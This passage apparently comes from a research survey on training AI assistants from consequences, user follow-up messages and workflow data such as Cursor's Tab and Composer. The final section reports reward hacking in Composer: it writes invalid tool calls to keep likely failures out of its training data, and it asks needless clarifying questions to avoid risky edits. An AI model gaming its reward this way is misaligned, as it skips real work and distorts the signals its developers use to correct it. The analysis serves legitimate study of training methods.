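The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to choose the more honest assistant. The second ratings differed by more than a point. The differences in the second rating, utility and regret were all statistically significant.

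This shows that an assistant trained entirely on simulated feedback can help real people make better choices. But the purchases were imaginary, and participants typically finished in about five minutes. The study included many people but only ten situations. Participants also read replies that the researchers had generated in advance instead of chatting freely with the models, so the study cannot show how either assistant would respond to a suspicious customer who kept asking questions.

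To check the simulated evaluator, the researchers had 30 people compare two shops in each of another ten scenarios. The language model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. That is a good sign, but even if the true rate of agreement on preferences were only 80%, the model would match the majority in all ten scenarios about 10% of the time.

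The tasks are also narrow. Liang and colleagues got similar results in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice, but these have the same structure as the shop, with three options, a list of features and a customer who already knows their requirement. There is some evidence of wider benefits. Training in the shop with hindsight feedback raised the average score on the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, from 0.44 to 0.50, while training with immediate feedback left it at 0.43.

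Partial hindsight also misses some errors, because customers learn nothing about the items they didn't buy. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model, and its racks were adjustable. The scoring rule gave her 0.81 instead of 1, but she saw nothing in the simulated outcome to show that she could have paid less. Similarly, a customer who leaves because the assistant wrongly said that nothing was suitable won't find out about the mistake.

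### When the world model is wrong

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by simulating outcomes with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7b. With PPO, average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model. Even a rough simulation was much better than immediate feedback, at least when the task was only to determine whether a purchase met a stated requirement.

A world model's errors can do more damage when the truth can't be looked up on a list. If the model always predicts that cheap dishwashers last twenty years, training will reward advice to buy them. The advice is bad even though the prediction meets the key condition of not depending on the assistant's claims. Meeting that condition removes the reward for giving users false hopes, but training still rewards advice that fits the world model's own overly optimistic predictions.

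The condition is also harder to meet when the assistant's words are the product. Whether the tenant's landlord agrees to end the lease depends on what the letter says, so the world model needs the letter to predict his reply. Training could then favour letters that are more likely to succeed in the world model's predictions than with a real landlord. Developers could withhold the rest of the conversation from the world model, but not the letter. The same problem arises with speeches, job applications and lessons, which assistants often write.

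Training a world model on human comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry formula can make it worse. Suppose a parcel arrives on Monday half the time and on Wednesday the other half. A judge sees two predicted days and picks the one closer to the actual day. Tuesday beats Monday whenever the parcel comes on Wednesday, and it beats Wednesday whenever the parcel comes on Monday. In every pair, each day therefore wins half the time, so the trained model gives each of the three days a probability of one third, even though the parcel never comes on Tuesday.

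*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it should not touch. Before the training, a small language model estimated the probability of an accident with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Training on truthful comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 simulated versions of the same push. When the training formula accounted for how the judge chose, the same comparisons caused almost no shift. The effect on decisions was smaller. It reduced utility by about 3 points per decision on the situations used in training, mainly because the model rejected safe pushes. The study covers one task and one small model, but the parcel example shows that the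 problem doesn't depend on robots.

It is also unclear how often a simulation gives an evaluator new information. *Augur* (2026) describes a test in which four language models judged 50 decisions, with and without a simulated timeline of how people would react. The timeline did not improve the judgments overall, although it helped more when the models could infer little from the decision's title.

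*From Control to Foresight* (2026), a concept paper, proposes showing users the simulated consequences before they decide. This could prevent a bad purchase instead of penalising the assistant for it later. But if the same assistant generates the preview, an overly positive preview could also make the user too optimistic.

### Luck and judging by results

Unlike a television's resolution, the outcome of a lot of advice depends on chance. Suppose a travel assistant can recommend a safe route or a tight connection. The tight connection saves 20 minutes four times out of five, but one time in five the passenger misses the last train and loses ten hours. On average, the tight connection makes the trip 104 minutes longer (0.2 × 600 − 0.8 × 20). But if evaluators compare the outcomes of one trip of each kind, they will prefer the tight connection 80% of the time.

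Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when people's choices depend on information the reward model isn't given. It proves that Bradley-Terry training then ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option, so the ranking may not reflect how much is at stake. The paper's opening example is about raters with different incomes, but luck has the same effect if the reward model is given only the conversation, so the model would score the tight connection higher even after a million trips.

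Developers could show evaluators ten simulated trips for each route, of which about two would end badly. Or they could collect numerical ratings that reflect the size of the loss, since a model fitted to those by least squares learns the average utility. But large losses can also cause problems. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training agents on the later profits of a simulated business. Runs that failed for technical reasons counted as a loss of $65,000. One such failure could make the other runs from the same day look good by comparison, even if they earned over $3,000 less than a reference run. The paper avoids this by scoring each run only on whether it beat the reference, which again ignores the size of the gain.

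People may also judge a past choice by its result even when they know the odds, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated a 1988 test by Baron and Hershey. Participants read that a doctor had decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, and that the operation had a 2% or 8% risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 1.66 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. In a later wave of the survey, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

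This bias is arguably less harmful in training than in judging doctors, because luck tends to even out over many cases. Rare disasters are an exception. If an operation has a 2% risk of death and evaluators see three simulated outcomes, the patient will survive in all three 94% of the time. Evaluators who judge by results would then find little to criticise in a recommendation to operate, even if the patient didn't need the operation.

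### Waiting for real outcomes

Feedback on real consequences requires no world model, but the consequences can take months to appear. By the time a user knows whether a change of career suited her, the developers will probably have replaced the model that advised her. Her rating is of little use for PPO, which learns from on-policy data, meaning interactions produced by the version of the model being updated. Developers could still use it with DPO, but by then her boss, her family and the economy will also have affected the result. Advertising companies face similar delays and often use short-term substitutes for slow outcomes, as *DMRL* (2026) describes. The section on adaptation discusses these substitutes.

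The closest work with real delayed outcomes is about forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a language model to predict real events and rewards it once they have resolved. This improved accuracy and calibration over the original models. The events don't depend on the model's forecasts, so the independence condition holds automatically. Advice, however, can affect outcomes because people act on it. *ReLiveGym* (2026) shortens the wait for outcomes by replaying weeks of recorded events to an AI agent and telling it after each simulated day how its earlier commitments turned out. This works for recorded events, but a recording can't show how a user would have responded to advice she never received.

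None of these projects trains an assistant on ratings from users who have lived with the consequences of its advice. Collecting such ratings seems feasible, since people act on what assistants tell them. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Developers could ask such users later how things went. The answers might differ a lot from the first ratings. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users improved their mood during conversations more than one that avoided a relationship, but it did not improve their psychosocial health over time.

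Waiting to ask for feedback doesn't help if the user never sees the result. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small models each night on the attempts that simulated users had seemed to approve of that day. In a customer-service test, customers could read the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had completed the task. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping test, users knew the outcome. For two weeks, the best version of this method kept the results of four of five models close to those from training on true outcomes, but those four had declined by day 60.

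Hindsight feedback also depends on users recognising bad results. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. In about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Hindsight feedback would probably have caught these cases. In about 50 others, users acted on conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, but most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The analysis could detect only what users mentioned in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. Those who didn't would presumably still give Claude a good rating.

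## Learning from what users say next

Feedback on consequences arrives late, if at all. A user's next message comes much sooner, and nobody has to ask for it. When the tenant tells assistant A that the letter is not quite what she needs, she is trying to get a better letter, but she is also judging the one she has. Her message is an inferred signal that covers one step beyond the reply. It shows how she reacted to the letter, but not what a landlord would have done with it.

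Most public research on such messages uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations. Its users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). A second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a website where people go to compare models, so its conversations are shorter and contain more odd or badly defined requests.

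### Rewarding any reply at all

The crudest signal is whether the user writes back. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested it on BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, using 3.1 million messages that people had sent it in 2022 and early 2023. They trained a classifier to predict whether the user would answer a given message from the bot. Without retraining the bot, they had it generate 20 candidate replies and kept the one with the highest predicted chance of an answer. They repeated this with other signals, such as whether the user would write at least 20 words, or at least five words that an emotion classifier labelled as joyful.

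| Signal used to choose replies | Net preference over original bot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User writes back | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least five joyful words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Net preference is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new reply minus the share in which they preferred the original. Choosing replies that would get an answer did not improve the bot by this measure, and it made controversial messages more common, possibly because people who feel provoked tend to write back. Combining joy with length halved the controversial messages, but it also raised the share of messages in which the bot asked for information from 32.5% to 49%. Pang and colleagues warn that less controversy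 could mean less discussion of serious matters such as injustice.

For an assistant, counting replies has another flaw, because a user with a complete answer has no reason to write back. A would earn two points because its first two letters were wrong and the tenant replied to each. B would earn only one, because she answered its question and then left to send the letter it wrote.

### How much feedback the messages contain

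Later researchers looked at what users write. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, meaning they contained no explicit feedback on the previous reply, while 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a sample the researchers read themselves, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the reply.

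Other researchers find much more feedback in the same collection. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26.5% of all user messages are repeat attempts with feedback, or about 36% of the messages that follow a reply. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions, though the sample of 34 is also small. Peng and colleagues wanted strong evidence of an attitude, such as "This is wrong." Jin and colleagues also counted refinements, such as a user who gets 20 ideas for summer camp themes and asks for 20 more creative ones. Liu and colleagues counted requests for missing information. Refinements and requests like these are ambiguous, since a user who asks for more detail may have found the answer thin or interesting.

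Praise makes up only 1.25% of user messages in Jin and colleagues' count, and they note that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

### Sorting messages into praise and complaints

The simplest way to use the content of follow-ups is to classify each one as positive or negative, then train the model to make praised replies more probable and criticised ones less probable. Liu and colleagues tested this with KTO, a training algorithm that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, not pairs of replies to compare. The training improved one small model, Mistral-7B, on most tests, but another, Vicuna-7B, barely changed on short questions and got worse on long ones.

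The labels are one likely problem. On full conversations, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified only 55% of messages as containing positive, negative or no feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. People did much better, with substantial agreement between two annotators.

Praise can also be a poor training signal. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, with some deliberately encouraging it to go further. Training on that praise would teach the model to comply with such requests.

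A positive or negative label also discards the most useful part of many complaints. For example, "Could you label the y-axis in this plot?" contains an exact instruction for improving the reply. To use such instructions, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the criticised replies and the users' complaints, had it write better versions, and trained the small models to imitate them. The results, described below, depend heavily on the test.

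### Training a reward model on reactions

A reward model trained on users' reactions can also score replies that no user has seen. To build one, Peng and colleagues had a language model sort reactions in WildChat into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and satisfaction. They dropped most of the neutral cases and numbered the remaining levels from 1 to 4, which left 186,000 labelled replies. Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the probability that a reply would get a reaction above each level, and adds these up:

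reward = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which lies between a correction (2) and positive engagement (3). Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these rewards are meant to be comparable across requests, so a developer could use a single cut-off to reject bad replies.

Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints, 0.3% of the data. This raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on tests where the right answer was to refuse, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on tests where the right answer was to help.

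Some of the labels may not reflect users' opinions. If a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the classifier to label the reply by its own judgment of quality. The researchers also relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a reply to a similar message within two turns. The published figures imply that about 30% of the final labels are positive, although only about one in 18 clear reactions in the original sample was positive. WildReward may therefore have partly learned the preferences of the language model used as the classifier.

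It still worked well as a training signal. Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write eight replies to each prompt, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a pair for DPO. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM, an existing reward model. When they generated the replies in advance instead of with the current policy, the average reached only 58.6.

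Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Drawing on many users is one advantage deployment records have over a small team of paid raters, who may share the same habits.

### Turning corrections into preference pairs

Jin and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), uses complaints to construct the comparisons that DPO needs. In one conversation from WildChat, a user asks for a 2,000-word essay and then objects, "i said 2000 + word". The model rewrites the essay in response, and the rewrite becomes the preferred reply, while the original becomes the rejected one.

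The method also uses a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered, which a language model writes after reading the user's messages. The researchers include the persona in the prompt during training so that the model being trained can learn which kinds of users want which kinds of answers. For requests without a complaint, they use a second version of RLHI, in which the model writes 64 replies and a reward model given the persona picks the best and worst.

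To test the result, Jin and colleagues took later conversations from 100 WildChat users and had OpenAI's o3 judge which replies each user would prefer. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B beat the original ChatGPT replies 32.5% of the time. After training on rewrites guided by complaints, it won 54.9% of the time with the persona in its prompt. But training on rewrites made without seeing the complaints raised the win rate to 47.3%, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on what the users had said.

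Filtering mattered even more. The researchers kept a rewrite only if an existing reward model scored it above the original, and they removed pairs that seemed to come from poor requests. Without these filters, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The final signal therefore combines users' complaints with a conventional reward model's scores.

The complaints may also have been attached to the wrong replies. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new assistant replies, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The user who wanted a longer essay was objecting to ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's essay may have had a different fault. This mismatch probably weakened the training signal, so RLHI might do better on a company's own chat records.

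Ten participants each judged 50 replies and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. Reported average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks also rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that experiment, however, simulated users relied on annotations by human experts to point out the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, which someone asking an assistant for help with a problem often can't do.

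### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a classifier, a rewrite and a reward model. They rely on the fact that a language model can often see what was wrong with its reply once it has read the user's response. Their method compares the model's probabilities for the words it wrote with and without that response. For each token in the reply:

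score = log [ P(token given the request, the follow-up and the reply so far) / P(token given the request and the reply so far) ]

A positive score means the token is more probable when the model is also given the follow-up, so training makes the token more probable in future. Training makes tokens with negative scores less probable.

In one of their examples, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The assistant answers, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers then add the objection to the original request, as a future message that should guide the answer, and calculate the probabilities of the same reply again. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

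| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

The score for the comma is log(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.00. The comma receives nearly all the penalty because it is where the reply went beyond a plain YES. The probabilities of the last two words barely change, since "is wet" is the natural way to continue after "YES, water" whatever the user wanted. Training makes the comma less probable after YES, which makes stopping there more probable, and it slightly boosts the correct answer. The method therefore assigns credit within a single reply without requiring new text from the model.

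Kleine Buening and colleagues call the second set of probabilities the "hindsight policy". The hindsight policy differs from the hindsight feedback in the previous section because the user has seen only the reply, not its consequences.

They also argue, under assumptions they call idealised, that the method raises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours replies that make the user's follow-up more likely. This works when the follow-up is thanks, because people are more likely to thank an assistant for a good reply. But the objection about YES or NO is far more likely after a wordy reply than after a plain YES, so applying Bayes' rule strictly would favour the wordy reply. The method presumably works on complaints because the model treats them as instructions, which the prompt's wording encourages.

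How the user phrases a complaint probably matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used the same kind of score to train a small model on mathematics, with feedback from another language model. When the feedback repeated the correct steps and fixed the first wrong one, the negative scores clustered around the error. When the feedback was a complete solution from elsewhere, the scores were negative almost throughout, even for correct steps, because the other solution used different wording. Average accuracy reached 35.8% with the first kind of feedback and 30.6% with the second, on a test of only 30 problems. Similarly, if a user pastes in her own version of a paragraph, the model may unlearn phrases that were fine.

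Unrelated follow-up messages seem to do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the scores for the email were close to zero. A change of subject sometimes produced weakly positive scores, as if the user had been satisfied.

In their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. The larger Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, improved on all five tests. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to single requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of difficult math and coding prompts. The larger Qwen model also fell slightly on this set, from 14.0 to 13.4, when the researchers trained it on random WildChat conversations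 instead.

Training the smallest model only to reproduce the replies in the data cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so imitation doesn't explain these gains.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model learned from | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of criticised replies | GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to random requests | Better in three of four comparisons on short questions, worse in all four on long ones |
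| Peng and colleagues | A reward model trained on reactions | The model before training | Average of six benchmarks up from 58.1 to 62.6 |
| Jin and colleagues | Rewrites guided by complaints | Rewrites made without the complaints | 54.9% against 47.3% in simulated user preference, 35.2 against 34.7 on AlpacaEval |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Changes in the probability of each token | The model before training | Larger Qwen model up on five of five tests, smallest model up on two and down on one |

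Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper compares its trained models with. Liu and colleagues asked whether complaints add anything to copying a stronger model. By that standard, their results on long questions are poor. On WildBench, a set of long and complex requests from real users, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 after training on guided rewrites of WildChat replies and 56.2 after training on fresh answers to random requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead compare a trained model with the same model before training. In that comparison, the guided rewrites would look like a great success for Mistral-7B, which started at −19.0, but not for Vicuna-7B, which fell from 26.0 to 23.4.

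The methods also differ in what the model learns to do. Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate entire rewrites by GPT-4o-mini. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article and then complains that it lacks dates. A rewrite that includes the dates meets a request the user had not yet made, and a model that imitates many such rewrites may learn to add things nobody requested. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the losses on WildBench, where most requests are already clear and detailed. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method could in principle have the same fault, but it can leave most of a reply alone and change only the parts that the follow-up makes less likely.

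The two studies also used different data and tests. Liu and colleagues relied on GPT-4o-mini's unreliable labels to find complaints, while Kleine Buening and colleagues used a collection already selected for feedback and let the model interpret each message. Liu and colleagues took their short questions from MT-Bench, which has only 80. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not use WildBench, so it is unknown whether their method would have avoided the losses there. Their own weak results were also on difficult prompts, which is consistent with the idea that follow-ups help more with style and instructions than with hard problems. However, the larger Qwen model improved on those prompts when trained on selected data, which is evidence against that idea.

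A fairer test would train the same model with each method on the same conversations, and include copying a stronger model as a baseline. It would also help to test the trained models with users, because almost all of the tests in the table score single replies and can't show whether people would complain less or get more done over a whole conversation.

### Users who never complain

Peng and colleagues found that 82% of the follow-up messages they sampled were neutral and 18% gave explicit feedback. The share of all assistant replies that get feedback is lower, because the last reply in every conversation has no follow-up. WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns according to Jin and colleagues, so about 39 of every 100 replies get no response. If 18% of the other 61 get explicit feedback, that is about 11 replies in every 100, and ten of those get complaints. This estimate is rough because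 the two studies used different versions of WildChat.

Some of the silent users got what they wanted, and others gave up. In the records, the tenant's last message to A before she abandoned the third letter looks the same as a delighted user's last message. The model therefore gets little evidence of success from these satisfied users, and it misses some of its worst failures, such as a reply so useless that the user saw no point in objecting.

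Errors that users don't notice are a more serious problem, because more data doesn't help. Suppose an assistant gives 100 people code that crashes and another 100 the wrong date for a tax deadline, and 60 of the first group complain but only two of the second. Training on those complaints will penalize the crashes 30 times as much as the wrong date, although the wrong date may do more harm. If a user thanks the assistant for the wrong date, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did for unfinished tasks, training may even reinforce the error.

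Follow-ups contain information about accuracy when users can spot the mistake. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model chooses a correct answer over a wrong one with a more attractive style, the larger version of WildReward scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. A paid rater, who does not have to run the code, might be more impressed by the style. But WildReward's advantage should shrink for questions whose answers users can't check.

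Cleaning the data removes still more people. Jin and colleagues kept only users with at least three conversations and used a language model to select those who gave meaningful feedback. These filters make sense for building personas, but they mean the trained model learns mostly from regular users who explain what they want. Beginners are probably less likely to appear in such data, and they may need different help than people who know how to correct an assistant.

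### Combining messages with purchases

Developers can learn about users who say nothing by looking at what they do. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents LOFA, a system that combines what users say with what they do. The researchers, several of whom work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, use records from shopping agents, which search for products and discuss them with customers.

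LOFA first trains the agent on sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent gets the conversation and a list of products, and must rank ten of them. Its reward depends on where it ranks the product the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.5 for third, about 0.29 for tenth, and 0 if it leaves the product out. An answer in the wrong format loses a point.

In the second stage, the agent learns from customers' next messages, using much the same comparison of probabilities as Kleine Buening and colleagues. A language model first sorts each message into one of five types:

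- criticism of a recommendation that ignored a stated requirement
- a new requirement that the agent could have worked out from the context
- a rejection without a reason
- a comparison between products that reveals a preference
- a change of subject or the end of the search

LOFA discards the last type because it provides little information about the recommendation. For the others, the language model writes a short explanation of what the customer disliked or wanted. The agent then scores its replies again, given the message and this explanation. The final reply has no next message, so LOFA uses a note on whether the customer bought anything instead.

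The two signals complement each other. Suppose a customer asks for running shoes, rejects the first three pairs because they are too narrow, and buys the fourth. The purchase shows which pair should have come first, but not why. The complaint shows that width mattered, which the agent can apply to other customers and shoes. Zhang and colleagues report that LOFA consistently outperformed strong baselines on recommendations, the helpfulness of replies and agreement with user satisfaction.

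A purchase is still an early result, because the customer hasn't worn the shoes yet and, like the buyers in the simulated shops, may be less happy once she has. The first stage also leaves out everyone who bought nothing, including those who were right not to buy. The note after the final reply adds some non-buyers back to the data, but it doesn't show whether a customer found the advice useless or decided that her old shoes would last another year.

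## Learning from what users do with the work

Workflow data is a record of what people do with an AI system's work, and a purchase is one example. Programming produces far more of this data than shopping does. A coding assistant usually runs inside the developer's editor, so the software can log whether she kept a suggestion. Other tools record how every file changes afterward.

### From the first keystroke to working software

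Suppose a developer is building a booking site for a hotel. Her assistant suggests a function that counts the nights in a stay, and she accepts it. She edits one line so that guests can't book a stay of zero nights. A week later, the function is still there. A colleague reviews her changes and merges them into the main version of the project, and the company releases the site in January. The function divides the hours of a stay by 24 and drops the remainder, so when the clocks go forward in March, the site charges some guests for one night too few.

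Every record from before March counts in the function's favour. The later records cover more of what the hotel cares about, but they depend more on things outside the assistant's control. For example, if the hotel had gone bankrupt in December, the company would not have released the function, however good it was.

| Record | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion accepted | The user thought it worth inserting | She may have inserted it only to read or rewrite it |
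| Suggestion edited | It fell short in a particular place | A tiny edit can fix a serious fault |
| Code still there later | Nobody needed to replace it | Nobody may have looked at it again |
| Code merged | A reviewer approved it | The review may have been hasty |
| Software released | Someone judged the whole product ready | Budgets and other people's work affect the date |
| Software working in use | It serves the people it was for | Faults can take months to appear and are hard to trace |

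### Teaching a model when to stay silent

The best-documented systems were built by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI. The figures below for both systems are the company's own, published without sample sizes or margins of error.

The first system, Tab, predicts a developer's next change whenever she types or moves the cursor. She presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives the company many acceptances and rejections to learn from.

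Bad suggestions distract people, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the developer will do next. One remedy is a separate filter. According to Jain, a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, in 2022 found that it calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back, using rewards like these:

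- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts
- −0.25 for a suggestion that the user rejects
- 0 for showing nothing

Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for silence. If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, its average reward is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so training favours showing it. With a 10% chance, the average is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so silence is better. In general, the average reward is the chance of acceptance minus 0.25, so showing a suggestion is better than silence only when that chance is above 25%. This method does not require training a second model to estimate the chance.

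The 25% threshold comes from the designers' judgement that an accepted suggestion does three times as much good as a rejected one does harm, not from the records. If they thought interruptions were more harmful, they could set the threshold at 40% with rewards of 0.60 and −0.40. Jain explains that the real reward is more complicated and also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code. If size didn't count, the reward for suggesting a closing bracket would be the same as for a whole function.

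Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes suggestions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. The method assumes on-policy data, meaning reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, the model makes somewhat different suggestions, and the earlier data doesn't show how users would respond to them. Cursor therefore releases the new version to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

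The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Having far fewer interruptions is a real benefit, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become 28% more useful.

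### Training an agent on its users' reactions

Cursor's second system, Composer, is an agent that can search a project, edit several files and run commands at a user's request. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one version, whose main reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions. The rewards reflected whether the code was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. The company added rewards for communication and coding style, and penalties for habits such as writing to-do lists and not finishing them. It also watched for new bad habits. At one point, the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

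A simulation of a computer can be very accurate, because it can run the same software. A simulation of the person giving the instructions is much less reliable. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Cursor published in March 2026, describe a way to train on real sessions instead:

1. Cursor puts the current version of Composer in front of users.
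2. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates the model to earn more reward.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become much worse.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. Each version learns mostly from sessions with the one before it, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The signal is still noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches of sessions.

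One of the tests, CursorBench, also comes from workflow data. It consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. The median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests that Cursor examined.

To measure the effect of the new training, Jackson and colleagues used A/B tests, in which different users get different versions at the same time. For Composer 1.5, an earlier version of the agent, the share of edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are small gains. If 80% of edits had persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring this to about 82%. The first two measures also resemble the user responses that the company trains on, so they can't show whether the projects themselves went better.

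### Two ways Composer earned reward without helping

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Both cases are reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

The first involved tool calls, the commands through which the agent reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer had written an invalid command. Composer then began writing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this kept the failures out of the training data.

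Discarding examples of broken commands can still make those commands more probable, because the model's probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. Honest attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less probable and everything else more probable, including broken commands. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples. If they also score −1, an honest attempt is the better choice.

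In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

The company hasn't published this reward, but numbers like Tab's could produce such a problem. An edit with a 20% chance of surviving would earn 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05 on average, while a question would earn zero. If the user's answer raised the edit's chance only to 24%, another question would still be the better choice. Silence is usually harmless in a tool that offers unrequested suggestions, but when someone has asked an agent to fix a bug, zero is too high a reward for not trying.

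Output-level feedback tends to make useful questions too rare, as with the tenant and her letter. Composer's reward made questions too common, even though it came from real users' behaviour. In both cases, the question's score didn't depend on what happened next. One solution would be to score a question by the edits the session eventually produces, and to count a session without edits as a failure if the user wanted code. Cursor says only that it noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

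Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A simulation records a higher score, while people trying to finish their work will object, so each hack reveals a flaw in the reward. This seems right for hacks that annoy people, but less convincing for code that hides an error message. The program appears to run, so the developer has no reason to remove the code and might even thank the assistant for it.

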